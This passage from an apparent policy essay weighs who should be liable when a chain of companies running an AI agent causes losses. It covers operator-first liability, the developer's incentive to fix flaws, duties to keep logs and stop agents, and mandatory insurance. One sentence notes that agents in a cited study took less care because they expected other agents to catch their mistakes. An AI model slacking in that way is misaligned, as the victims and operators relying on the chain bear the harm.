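One option is to hold a single organisation, normally the one that runs the agent, responsible to outsiders for everything in the chain. The Brazilian suppliers would then make one claim against the company in Lyon, without having to find out whether the fault lay in the model, the update or the invoice service. The company chose the agent, profits from it and decides what it can access, and it can refuse to use vendors that won't provide logs or a way to stop the agent. It would also have a reason to keep the chain short. In one of IMDA's case studies, the drug company MSD by default restricts agents built into vendors' products to those products, because their behaviour across several systems may be untested.

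The case for sharing duties is that the operator often can't fix the problem. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that some safeguards work better in the model than in each product built on it. It cites the experience of the US, where software companies shifted risk onto users who had little control over it.

If only operators are liable, a developer may leave a flaw unfixed even when repairing it would cost far less than the harm it causes. Suppose a flaw in a model costs each of 10,000 companies €1,000 a year, or €10 million in total. The developer could fix it for €1 million, while each company would have to spend €5,000 a year to protect itself. No company will spend €5,000 to save €1,000, and none is a large enough customer to make the developer act, so the losses continue. If the developer had to pay even a fifth of them, it would save money within a year by fixing the flaw.

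But if five companies share duties and each is liable only for its own part, the victim has to prove what each one did, using logs that the companies hold. A company may also take less care if it expects the other four to catch its mistakes, much as the agents did in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams.

The operator should probably answer to the victim first and then recover money from whoever caused the loss. This gives the victim one organisation to pursue, and the developer and vendor still have a reason to fix what only they can fix. For this to work, the other companies need duties of their own, above all to keep usable logs, hand them over quickly and help stop the agent at any hour. Their contracts also shouldn't be allowed to cap what they owe at a few months' fees.

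This arrangement fails if the operator can't pay. A business could run its agents through a small subsidiary with €1,000 in the bank, leaving the suppliers with almost nothing to recover. Many countries require drivers to carry insurance for much the same reason, and they could require it of companies whose agents can make large payments or sign large contracts. Without such insurance, the suppliers should be able to claim directly from the vendor or the developer for the part of the loss that each one caused.
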